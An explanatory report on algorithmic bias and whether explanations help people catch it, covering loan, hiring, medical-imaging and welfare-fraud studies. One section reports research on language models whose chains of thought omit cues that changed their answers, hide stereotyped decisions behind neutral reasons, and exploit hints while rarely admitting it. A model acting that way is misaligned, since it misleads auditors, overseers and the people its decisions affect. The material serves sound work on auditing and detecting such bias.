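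Nearly 67% of the participants had not known that a model could be systematically biased. Someone unaware of this may take a highlighted collarbone for a software quirk, or assume the model has found something a human would miss. Jabbour said that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it communicates. The researchers thought that training, or explanations in words, might work better than heat maps.

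Senoner and colleagues suggest instead that the gain with the normal model may have been modest because clinicians who saw absurd heat maps from biased models lost trust in the good ones. That is possible, but clinicians that suspicious should also have resisted the biased predictions better than they did.

Clinicians taking an online survey could not examine the patient again or ask a colleague, as they could on a ward, and with only six cases they had little chance to learn how the models behaved. The published figures also cover accuracy across all patients, not the gap between older and younger ones. Still, heat maps are commonly used to explain medical images, and here they did little to counter a fault the researchers had made easy to see.

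### An explanation that names sex, and one that names a college

Hidden bias in lending or benefits often works through a proxy, which is harder to recognise than a highlighted bone. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) compared bias through a proxy with bias through sex itself. Their 350 online participants predicted whether applicants for small loans would repay on time, with help from a logistic regression. The applications were real, but the researchers added an invented sex to each one and made women more likely to be recorded as late. Some participants worked with a model that used sex, and the others with one that instead used the applicant's college, which was sometimes a women's college.

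Each participant judged ten applicants, five women and five men. The model always predicted on-time repayment for two of the women and three of the men, so women's approval rate (40%) was about 0.67 of men's (60%). A participant could bring that ratio to 1 by overruling just one of the three refusals of women. Some participants also saw a bar chart of how much each input had contributed to the prediction.

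Participants were more likely to say that the model was unfair when the chart listed sex, but a chart that listed the college made no significant difference to how fair they thought the model was. But in both cases, people who saw the chart approved fewer women than people who did not, and the ratio of women's to men's approval rates fell.

Participants' written reasons suggest how this happened. Some people who saw that a women's college had counted against an applicant wrote that it was not a good college. They had apparently used the chart to learn what a bad application looked like, while people without a chart relied on their own impressions of the colleges. Others tried to ignore sex when the chart listed it, and those who mentioned it while judging women tended to predict repayment or stay neutral, but they were too few to reverse the overall effect.

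Explanations also raised measured accuracy, but this is weak evidence in their favour. Goyal and colleagues estimated the right answers from data in which they had made women more likely to repay late, so agreeing with the model's bias could count as accurate. They also counted a neutral answer as agreement with the model, which may overstate how many participants agreed.

Goyal and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Xinru Wang, Chen Liang and Ming Yin on bidding for rental housing, in which explanations also led people to make less fair decisions. The effect persisted after participants lost access to the model and its explanations. A reviewer could therefore carry a model's bias into cases that the model never scores.

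### More overrides, but not better ones

Explanations can also prompt people to overrule a model more often without helping them choose which answers to overrule. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked people to decide from short biographies whether someone was a professor or a teacher. An AI recommended an answer. When it was wrong, it followed a stereotype, labelling women professors as teachers and male teachers as professors.

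The researchers built two models that gave identical recommendations, one using gendered words and the other using words relevant to the job. Participants saw either no explanation or a LIME explanation that highlighted the words their model had used. Any difference in participants' decisions therefore came from the explanation, not from the quality of the advice.

In *When Should Humans Override AI?*, Gallaga found that people who saw gendered words highlighted thought the AI was less fair and overruled it 4.5 percentage points more than people who saw job-related words highlighted. The extra overrides went against the stereotype, for example by changing the recommendation for a woman from teacher to professor. But participants changed right recommendations as readily as wrong ones, so they were no more accurate than people who saw no explanation.

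Overrides like these can still narrow a gap between groups. Suppose the AI labels 20 women as teachers, and ten of them are really professors. If a reviewer changes six of the labels at random, on average three changes will be right and three wrong. There will still be ten mistakes, but they will now be seven professors labeled as teachers and three teachers labeled as professors. If only five of the 20 women were professors, changing eight labels at random would, on average, correct two errors and create six.

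The explanations that highlighted job-related words had the opposite effect. They made the AI look sensible, and participants' decisions then reinforced the stereotype, even though the recommendations were exactly as skewed as the other model's. This should worry an organisation that has deleted sex from a model's inputs, because the model's explanations will look more respectable and staff may challenge its biased outputs less often.

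Schoeffer and colleagues found that people overruled the AI more when they thought it was unfair, whether or not it was wrong. Perceived unfairness is therefore a poor guide to errors, just as stated trust is a poor guide to reliance. People may also be suspicious of a model whose explanation mentions sex even when sex is relevant, as in a medical model for a disease that affects men and women differently.

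### Warning people about the bias

An explanation often doesn't reveal that a college is a proxy for sex, but an organisation could tell its staff directly. Halfway through their experiment, Goyal and colleagues told participants that the model's approval rate for women was below 80% of its rate for men, a common warning sign of discrimination in the US. They also showed some participants a chart of how strongly each college was associated with women or men. Everyone then judged ten more applicants.

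Some participants saw no explanations and worked with a model that used colleges. Telling them about both the bias and the colleges led more of them to call the model unfair, but did not make approvals significantly more equal between women and men. They knew there was a problem but could not see which refusals it had affected. Participants who also had explanations approved more women after the warning, and the ratio of women's to men's approvals rose. Measured accuracy fell by about one percentage point in the group that received the full information.

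Much of the gain from combining explanations with warnings only reversed the harm that the explanations had done. The researchers found no significant difference in the fairness or accuracy of decisions between people who had both and people who had neither. Participants also knew by then that the experiment was about fairness, and the 80% rule gave them a target. Some remained unmoved, including one who wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

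*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent experiment in which 48 members of the public granted or denied parole. To measure bias, the researchers assigned the same criminal histories to Black and white male and female parole candidates, much as in a paired test of a model. Each participant made decisions alone, with an AI's recommendations, and with a warning graphic beside each recommendation that showed how biased the AI supposedly was against an ethnic group.

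Participants' decisions showed less bias by both sex and ethnicity with the graphics than without any aid, but they were only marginally fairer than decisions made with the same kind of recommendations and no graphics. The researchers had balanced the recommendations and generated the bias figures at random, so there was no biased model to catch. The experiment is better evidence that a reminder about bias, together with even-handed advice, can improve people's own decisions. It is also a reason not to assume that a human reviewer will be fairer than the model.

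### What a human reviewer needs

An organisation that relies on human review to correct bias is assuming that its reviewers can do several things in turn. For a loan officer who reviews the refusal of a woman from a women's college, they are:

| The reviewer must | In this case |
|---|---|
| Notice the input | See that the college lowered the score |
| Know that it is a proxy | Know that the college admits mainly or only women |
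| Know whether it is a fair reason | Know whether its graduates really repay less often than similar applicants |
| Know whether this output is wrong | Have other evidence that this applicant is likely to repay |
| Be free to act | Have the time and authority to approve the loan |

The refusal stands if the officer fails at any step. If the officer has a 70% chance of completing each step after completing the ones before it, the chance of correcting a wrongful refusal is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. An explanation helps mainly with the first step, and only if it lists the college. It may leave the college out, or match the model less closely for women than for men.

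Even some people who had been warned found it hard to recognize a college as a proxy. One of Goyal's participants suspected that an applicant's college admitted only women, but did not know how to find discrimination in the charts. Others forgot which colleges admitted only women. A lender could print a college's association with gender beside its name, but it would first have to find the proxy.

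Evidence about the individual case may be the hardest thing to supply. A factory worker can look at the circuit board and a doctor can order another test, but a loan officer usually has only the application the model has already scored. Without independent evidence, the officer can only approve more women in general, and will approve some who cannot repay along with some whom the model wrongly rejected. US law also forbids lenders to consider sex in these decisions, so an officer who approved an applicant because she was a woman might create a new legal problem.

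Participants in these experiments could usually overrule the AI by choosing a different answer. At work, an override may need a written reason or a manager's approval, and staff may fear that they will be blamed for an override that turns out badly but not for following the model. They may also have very little time. The factory workers spent about five seconds on each picture and the radiologists about ten, which was long enough to inspect a highlighted spot but would be too short to look up a college's repayment record.

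Reviewers also need to see the cases a tool did not flag. A nurse gets no explanation for a patient the tool failed to flag, so even careful review of every alert cannot show that the tool misses more patients in one group. Similarly, a fraud investigator who sees only flagged claimants cannot tell whether the tool ignored other people with the same records.

A successful override corrects only one decision, so the loan officer also needs a way to report the problem to somebody who can retrain or withdraw the model. Otherwise, the next applicant from the same college will get the same low score, and the application may go to a colleague who has never heard of the college.

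## Can a language model's own explanation reveal its bias?

A language model can give its reasons in plain sentences, whereas a loan officer who gets a bar chart of inputs has to work out what each bar means. The model may write its reasons after its answer, as a justification, or before it, as a step-by-step "chain of thought". Either way, the reasons are more text from the same model. SHAP and occlusion calculate contributions from changes in the model's output, but a language model's written reasons need not match whatever determined its answer. For example, it can write that an applicant lacked experience when the applicant's name changed the decision.

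Many researchers treat the chain of thought as an explanation. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) found that 16 of 42 medical AI papers (38%) presented it as a way to make a model interpretable, compared with an average of 25% across fields.

### Reasons that leave out the stereotype

Miles Turpin and colleagues were among the first to document that a model's explanation can omit what influenced its answer, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Turpin's team added cues that pushed the model towards one answer, such as a pattern in the position of the right answers to earlier questions or a suggestion from a supposed expert. The cues systematically influenced the answers, but the models' reasoning justified those answers without mentioning the cues.

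Turpin and colleagues also tested for social bias, using 2,592 questions according to *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026). Each question describes two people who differ in one characteristic, such as race, age or religion, and asks something the description doesn't settle. The researchers added weak evidence, such as what each person was doing, which could make either answer look slightly more plausible. A model could then choose by stereotype and cite the weak evidence as its reason. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) reports that the models' explanations did hide social bias in this way.

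Matton and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 100 times whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified for a nursing job, and it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the candidates' sexes and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. The model's explanations often cited age, skills and personality, but never gender. In one, it credited the 54-year-old woman with more life experience, although it had usually rejected the same candidate when the candidate was a man.

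An explanation can also leave out a safeguard against bias. Another question described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale, and asked which was incompetent. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o nearly always replied that they couldn't tell because the question was ambiguous. But when Matton and colleagues removed the men's wealth from the description, both models often chose the man who had asked for help. The question was just as ambiguous, so the mention of wealth must have contributed to the models' caution. Their developers had probably trained them to avoid such judgements about poor people. An omission therefore shows that an explanation is incomplete, but not whether the missing factor did any harm.

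### How often reasoning models admit using a hint

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) gave two of these models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, multiple-choice exam questions with hints added, and measured how often the chain of thought mentioned a hint that had changed the answer. The six types of hint included an answer suggested by the user and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. Young reports that Claude's chain of thought mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so greater detail did not indicate a more complete explanation. When further training led models to exploit hints to earn higher scores, their chains of thought mentioned this less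 than 2% of the time.

How often a model's explanation mentions a cue that changed its answer depends heavily on the cue. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, told models that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. DeepSeek-R1 described the professor's influence in 59% of the cases where it had switched to that answer, while an older DeepSeek model without the reasoning training did so in only 7%. But DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of a black square beside one of the options only 25% of the time, and it never acknowledged changing its answer because the user had asked "Are you sure?"

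Chua and Evans suggest that models may treat some influences as more acceptable to mention than others. If so, a model may be especially unlikely to mention race or sex as a reason for rejecting someone. Telling the models that had no reasoning training to include all relevant factors did not significantly help. Training may be part of the cause, since many developers use a second model to score whole responses. When Chua and Evans had GPT-4o score pairs of responses that gave the same answer, it usually preferred the one that left out the cue.

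Young repeated Chen's test in 2026 on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions. The models acknowledged between 39.7% (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of the hints that influenced their answers. This rate depended more on a model's family and training than on its size. The low figures from 2025 therefore do not apply to every reasoning model. The exact rates are uncertain because three ways of classifying the same responses gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

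Which text a person can read also matters. Reasoning models usually produce a long stretch of private "thinking" followed by a shorter answer for the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced one of 12 such models. In 55.4% of these cases, the model acknowledged the hint only in its thinking, and in 11.8% it didn't acknowledge the hint at all. Somebody who read only the answers would therefore have seen the hint acknowledged in about a third of cases, compared with 88% for somebody who also read the thinking. A rejected job applicant is unlikely to see the thinking, and an employer sees it only if the model's supplier makes it available.

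These tests use exam questions with planted hints. A hint is a single sentence that points to one answer, so a model can easily quote it. A name at the top of a résumé may have a smaller influence, spread over everything the model writes about the candidate.

### Hiring with realistic details

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked language models which candidates to interview. They used real résumés and changed the names to suggest a Black or white, male or female candidate. Every prompt told the model not to discriminate. The instruction seemed to work when the prompt was short, and four models with public weights had racial gaps of less than two percentage points.

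The gaps grew when the researchers added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, the racial gap in Mistral Small's interview rates rose from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The largest gap in the main results was 12 points. Every gap favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Deleting the phrases about diversity from Meta's description left the gaps about the same size.

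Asking the three commercial models to reason before they answered removed the gap in the Meta test. The gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks searched the written reasoning for any mention of race or gender, using keywords and a review by GPT-4o, and found none. They looked more closely at Claude 4 Sonnet with its trained reasoning switched on, in a setting where it interviewed Black and female candidates 10 to 11 points more often. The name had reversed the decision for 63 résumés, and in every case the reasoning contained neutral justifications and no mention of race or gender.

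An employer cannot assume its own model would be biased in the same direction. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) found that ten of thirteen models favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.8 points. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, and two models, including the more recent GPT-5.4-mini, showed no clear gap. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), models favoured non-white candidates when the job advert used inclusive language, but penalised them when it used coded language about fitting the company's culture.

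Asking a model for reasons can also change its decision. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) removed names from 100 résumés in Singapore and created 4,000 versions with languages, hobbies and activities that suggested different ethnic groups and genders. Models favoured the versions that suggested Chinese and Caucasian men, and asking for an explanation may have made the bias worse. In Karvonen and Marks's Meta test, asking for an explanation reduced the bias, so an employer who adds a request for reasons should measure the gaps between groups again.

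### Editing the model's internal representations

Karvonen and Marks reduced the gaps by changing how the models processed race and gender internally. At each layer, a language model represents the text as lists of numbers called activations. The researchers ran each model on invented scenarios that differed in the person's race, and averaged the activations separately for Black and white people. The difference between the two averages is a direction, u, along which the activations vary with race. They found a direction for gender in the same way.

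While the model read a résumé, they moved each activation v to a neutral point on that direction:

edited v = v − (v·u − b) × u.

Here v·u is the activation's position along the direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions. If the averages are 4 and 2, b is 3. A résumé at 4.4 and another at 1.8 both move to 3, and the rest of their activations stay the same. Later steps can no longer use that direction to tell the two candidates apart. The researchers repeated the edit for every word at every layer.

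The edit usually reduced the gaps to less than 1 point, and always to less than 2.5. It also lowered scores on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, by only 0.1 to 1.1 points for three of the models and by 3.7 points for the smallest, Gemma-3 12B.

The edit also worked when the résumé contained no name. Karvonen and Marks took anonymous résumés and added membership of the alumni network of either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one of similar standing (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured candidates from the Black colleges, and the edit removed most of this gap. The researchers had found the race direction using separate data that contained no résumés, so the result suggests that the models were inferring race from the college and not only judging its quality.

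An employer that rents a commercial model over the internet can't make this edit, because it has no access to the activations. Karvonen and Marks could apply it only to the models with public weights. They also treated race as Black or white and gender as male or female, and their scenarios usually lacked a detailed job description.

Internal representations may reveal a bias before it affects any decision. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, found directions that represent a model's estimate of a user's expertise. The user's gender, race and social class shifted this representation even when the model's answers showed no gap between groups. Artificially changing the representation altered the model's behaviour in a hiring task. This fits the results with company details, where a model that looked fair with one prompt was biased with another. But such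 a shift is only a warning sign, because a model can represent a group differently without treating it worse. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) similarly argues that bias comes from how a model uses information about race, not from having it.

The same work found information about race and ethnicity spread over many internal units, with separate parts for group labels, places and languages. That would help explain why *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, the credit study described earlier, missed the model's information about race when it searched for individual features. A direction can combine many units, so it doesn't depend on finding that information in one place. A single direction may still miss some parts, and Karvonen and Marks suggest that future edits could cover several directions at once.

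### Searching for what models leave out

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) presents an automated search for biases that a model doesn't mention. The method needs only the model's inputs and outputs, and nobody has to list the suspected biases in advance.

First, a separate language model reads 30 sample applications and suggests attributes that might influence a decision, such as religion or writing style. For each attribute, it writes two versions of every application it uses, one that strengthens the attribute and one that removes it. A check discards attributes whose two versions also differ in other ways. The model under test then decides on both versions and writes out its reasoning. The method reports an unmentioned bias if changing the attribute reverses significantly more decisions in one direction than in the other and the reasoning cites the attribute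 in no more than 30% of the reversed pairs.

Suppose a lender's model judges 1,000 applications in two versions, with formal and informal wording. It approves 60 applicants only in the formal version and 25 only in the informal one. The gap in approval rates is

(60 − 25) ÷ 1,000 = 3.5 percentage points.

If tone made no difference, the 85 reversals in this invented example would split about evenly, and a split as uneven as 60 to 25 would occur less than once in a thousand tests. Testing dozens of attributes will produce some uneven splits by chance, so the method requires stronger evidence for each attribute when more are tested.

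Arcuschin and colleagues applied it to seven models making decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. These were some of the larger gaps:

| Decision | Version the model favoured | Model | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Black candidate | QwQ-32B | 5.1 |
| Hiring | Better Spanish | QwQ-32B | 4.0 |
| Loan | Applicant from an ethnic minority | Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0 |
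| Loan | More proficient English | Gemma 3 27B | 4.8 |
| Loan | More formal tone | Gemma 3 27B | 4.4 |
| Admission | Female applicant | QwQ-32B | 6.0 |
| Admission | Name that did not sound white | Gemma 3 12B | 5.8 |

The gender biases that the explanations didn't mention all favoured women, and the racial ones all favoured minorities, which agrees with Karvonen and Marks's findings. The preferences about language were a new finding, and a lender that rewards formal English may disadvantage immigrants.

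Two loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, citing the applicant's debts relative to income, and approved the other, reasoning that creditworthiness outweighed the same debts. Neither response cited religion. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

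To check the method, the researchers instructed a model to favour certain applicants and not to mention doing so. The method found 85% of these planted biases and got the direction right each time. It is less reliable for biases that nobody planted. It can't find an attribute that the first language model fails to suggest, and about a third of the gaps it reported have 95% confidence intervals that include zero. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic effect on decisions, so a person still has to judge whether an effect is unfair.

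The method can also miss a bias when a model mentions an attribute but denies that it affected the decision, because the method counts a denial as a mention and would drop the attribute even if the denial were false. Grok 4.1 Fast discussed applicants' backgrounds far more than the other models did. It referred to one race-related attribute in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In loan decisions, it described such facts as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". All seven models date from 2025, and newer ones may disclose their reasons more or less often.

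### What an admission and a silence are worth

Some researchers think that these results have made people too sceptical of written reasoning. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) compares a chain of thought to a scratchpad. If a model needs the scratchpad to solve a hard problem, it has to write down much of what it is doing, so a monitor can learn a lot even if the model leaves some things out. This argument is weaker for hiring because, as Karvonen and Marks point out, a model can screen a résumé without working through many steps and can easily produce a plausible justification for either decision.

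In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that an explanation which omits a hint may be incomplete without being false. They took chains of thought that didn't mention the hint and replaced each one with three dots. In many of their tests, this changed more than 20% of the answers, so the written reasoning had affected the answer despite leaving out the hint. They also generated many responses to the same question. With a professor's hint, the chance that at least one of 16 responses mentioned it was close to 90% for one small model, but below 50% for two others. When the hint was in the metadata or marked with black squares, generating more responses made little difference.

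An auditor could use this idea by running the same résumé many times and checking whether any response mentions race. This probably would not have helped with the hiring models, because none of the responses examined mentioned race or gender in their reasoning. It matters little to a rejected candidate whether an explanation that leaves out race is false or just incomplete.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a more practical standard, under which an explanation is faithful if it helps an observer predict what the model will do with a similar input. It argues that models' explanations often do this. By this standard, GPT-3.5's reasons for choosing the female nurse were poor, because a reader who believed them would have expected it to choose the same candidate after the swap.

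Like other explanations, written reasoning is better evidence when it mentions a bias than when it doesn't. Chua and Evans's figures for DeepSeek-R1 and the professor's hint show by how much. Applied to 1,000 answers, their rates give:

| | Hint changed the answer | Hint did not change it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning says the hint changed the answer | 83 | 49 | 132 |
| Reasoning does not say so | 57 | 811 | 868 |
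| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Before reading the reasoning, an auditor would put the chance that the hint changed an answer at 14%. An admission raises that chance more than fourfold, to 63% (83 ÷ 132), while silence only halves it, to about 7% (57 ÷ 868).

In general, if p is the chance of an influence before reading, r is the share of real influences that the model admits, and f is the share of other cases in which it wrongly claims one, then

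chance of an influence after silence = p(1 − r) ÷ [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

If a model mentions 7% of the influences on its answers and never reports a false one, the lack of a mention lowers the chance of influence only from 14% to 13%. If it never mentions any influence, r and f are both zero and the chance stays at p. The hiring models were close to this second case. Their reasoning looked the same whether or not the candidate's name had decided the outcome, so an employer would have learned nothing about bias from reading it.

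An admission is not proof either, since 49 of the 132 in the table were wrong. An employer who finds a mention of race in a model's reasoning should change the name on the résumé and run the model again. The employer should also be wary if such mentions disappear after an update, because a developer could train a model to stop mentioning race without changing any of its decisions.

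## Which tests find bias that explanations miss?

Outcome tests and paired tests examine a system's decisions rather than the reasons given for them, so a misleading explanation can't distort the results. The hiring models' reasoning never mentioned race or gender, but researchers found the bias by counting how often each group got an interview. Both kinds of test need data that explanations don't, and each can miss a bias that the other would catch.

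### Comparing results across groups

To run an outcome test, an auditor collects past cases that show what the system decided, what turned out to be true, and which group each person belongs to. These three facts are enough to calculate any of the group gaps defined earlier, such as the gap in missed cases.

The gap may be due to chance. Suppose the alert missed 20 of 100 deteriorating patients in group a and 30 of 100 in group b. The standard error of the difference between two rates p₁ and p₂, measured on n₁ and n₂ people, is

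√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂].

The standard error of the gap here is about 6 percentage points, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 2 points in group b's favour to 22 points against it. With ten times as many patients and the same rates, the range would be 6 to 14 points against group b. A small hospital may need years of records to test its alert for bias against one minority group.

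Decision-makers never learn some true outcomes. A benefits agency that investigates only flagged claims learns which flags were wrong, but not which incorrect claims the tool missed. It can estimate how many the tool missed by investigating a random sample of unflagged claims. If the tool left 4,500 of group b's claims unflagged, and investigators find errors in 10 of a random 200, then about 5% of the 4,500, or 225, contain errors. If the tool correctly flagged another 150 claims from the group, it missed about 225 of 375 incorrect claims, or 60%. The agency would then do the same for group a. This means investigating hundreds of people whom nobody suspected, most of whom did nothing wrong. To run a similar test, a lender would have to approve some applicants it would normally refuse.

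An outcome test also can't identify the cause of a gap between groups. An alert might miss more patients in one group because of its model, or because nurses measure those patients' vital signs less often. And the test relies on the recorded outcomes being correct. If investigators are quicker to label foreign claimants' mistakes as fraud, a model that reproduces those labels will look accurate for every group.

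### When nobody recorded the group

Many organisations don't know which group each person belongs to. US rules generally forbid lenders from asking about applicants' ethnicity, except on mortgage applications. People can also decline to answer.

Missing data can decide the result of a test. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) studied 116 audits of automated hiring tools that employers, suppliers and auditors had published because of a New York City law. The law's measure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. A ratio below 0.8 breaches the four-fifths rule, the 80% warning sign from the earlier loan experiment. The study found that many of the tools could breach the rule, depending on which groups the applicants with missing data belonged to.

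In an invented example, a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, which gives women an impact ratio of 0.9. It also selects 10 of 50 applicants who did not state their sex. If all 50 were women, the tool selected 55 of 150 women, or about 37%, and the ratio falls to 0.73. If all 50 were men, women had the higher selection rate.

An organisation could instead guess people's groups from their names and addresses. Wrong guesses usually make a gap look smaller, because they mix the groups together. With two groups of equal size, and a share e of each guessed wrongly at random,

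measured gap = (1 − 2e) × true gap.

If 20% of the guesses about who belongs to a minority are wrong at random, a true gap of 10 points will look like a gap of 6. But if the method mostly recognises members of the minority who live in poor neighbourhoods, it could exaggerate the gap.

### Running the same case twice

A paired test avoids this problem because the auditor chooses the group, for example by changing the name on a copy of each application. The auditor then counts the decisions that change. This doesn't require knowing anyone's real group or what happened to them afterwards, but it does require permission to run the system.

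Language models can give different answers to the same question, so the auditor should also submit some pairs of identical copies. If 3% of decisions change between identical copies and 4% change when the names differ, most of the changes are probably noise. Changes that mostly favour one group are better evidence of bias, as in the automated search for unmentioned biases.

A paired test measures only the effect of what the auditor changed, so changing the recorded group would not reveal a proxy such as the group-blind lender's postcode index. The test also can't show which of two different decisions was right, or how many real applicants the bias affects. A test of the model alone misses anything staff do with its output.

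### A health-care tool that predicted cost instead of need

Paired tests, some outcome tests and accurate explanations can all miss a bias if the model predicts the wrong thing. The best-known example is a commercial tool that US health systems used to choose patients for programmes offering extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined the tool's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for the programme. It referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who decided whether the patients would benefit.

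The programme was for people with complex health needs, but the tool predicted each patient's costs for the following year. Sicker patients generally cost more, but at the same level of illness, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest possible reasons, including difficulty in getting to appointments, lower trust in the health system and discrimination by doctors. Patients who don't get treatment don't generate bills, so the tool gave Black patients lower scores than equally sick white patients.

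Only the last of these comparisons exposes the bias:

| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average score (percentile) | 52 | 50 |
| Cost in the following year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost in the following year, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The tool was well calibrated for the costs it predicted, since a given score meant about the same cost for Black and white patients. Selection rates would also have been reassuring, because Black patients made up about 12% of the records and 17.7% of the patients identified automatically. They should have made up more of those identified, because they were sicker. Obermeyer and colleagues found this by comparing the scores with diagnoses, blood tests and blood pressure readings, which measured health without using cost.

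An explanation of the scores would not have revealed the problem, however accurate it was. The tool's inputs included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and past costs, but not race. An explanation might have told a Black patient that low spending last year had lowered the score, and this would have been true. Write R for the score, C for the patient's actual cost and H for the patient's need, all on a common scale. The error in using the score as a measure of need is

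R − H = (R − C) + (C − H).

The first bracket, the error in predicting cost, was similar for both groups. The bias was in the second, the mismatch between cost and need. SHAP divides up the difference between R and the average score without using C or H, so it would give the same explanation however well or badly cost measured need. A paired test would also have missed the bias, because the tool had no race input to change.

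Telling readers that the score predicted cost would have been more useful than any list of inputs, but only if they knew that the relationship between cost and need differs by race. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the model would have passed a conventional validity check, because cost would have counted as a reliable measure.

### How much a better target changed

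Obermeyer and colleagues used a simulation to estimate the effect of removing the bias. They repeatedly replaced a healthier white patient just above the threshold with a sicker Black patient just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

No real model could be expected to achieve this, because the simulation used the illnesses that patients turned out to have. The researchers therefore also trained three new models on the same inputs and changed only the target:

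| What the model predicted | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. The model became worse at finding expensive patients and better at finding sick ones, so a health system that mainly wants to save money might still prefer the old target. The number of chronic conditions is also an imperfect measure of need, because doctors can only record illnesses they have diagnosed.

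Doctors did little to correct the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and the researchers' test suggests that the difference could be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the share to 26.9%.

The tool's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers changed the target to a mixture of health and cost but kept the inputs and training method the same, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

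Auditors may be able to spot a bad target with less data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tested a method called AEquity on the same choice between total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions. The method could identify the least biased target from 1,024 patients' records, about 3% of those available. Someone still has to suggest the alternative targets and obtain data on them.

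### Amsterdam's readable fraud model

Amsterdam tried to build a transparent and fair model for detecting welfare fraud, a subject that was already sensitive in the Netherlands. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* recounts an earlier childcare benefits scandal, in which an algorithm played a leading part and officials falsely accused tens of thousands of Dutch families of fraud. Amsterdam's model, Smart Check, scored new welfare applications and sent the suspicious ones to an investigator, who could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. The city wanted to investigate fewer people while finding a higher share of incorrect applications.

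Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a readable model from the same family as the pneumonia model in which researchers found the asthma rule. Its 15 inputs did not include gender, nationality or ethnic background. In 2023 the city released Smart Check's code and technical documents in response to a public records request. The Pulitzer Center notes that the disclosures also included several versions of the model and data on how it had assessed real applicants.

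Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes how journalists then tested the model over eight months. European data protection law prevented the city from handing over individual records, so the journalists designed tests and the city ran them and returned totals. For each group, they received the numbers of right and wrong flags and of right and wrong decisions not to flag. These were the results for the original model:

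| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures and against Dutch applicants by the last. The figures imply that about 47% of the Dutch applications in these data were worth investigating, compared with 60% of the others. When these rates differ, the measures cannot all be equal for both groups. The rates may also be unreliable, because the city admitted that its definition of "worth investigating" was open to interpretation.

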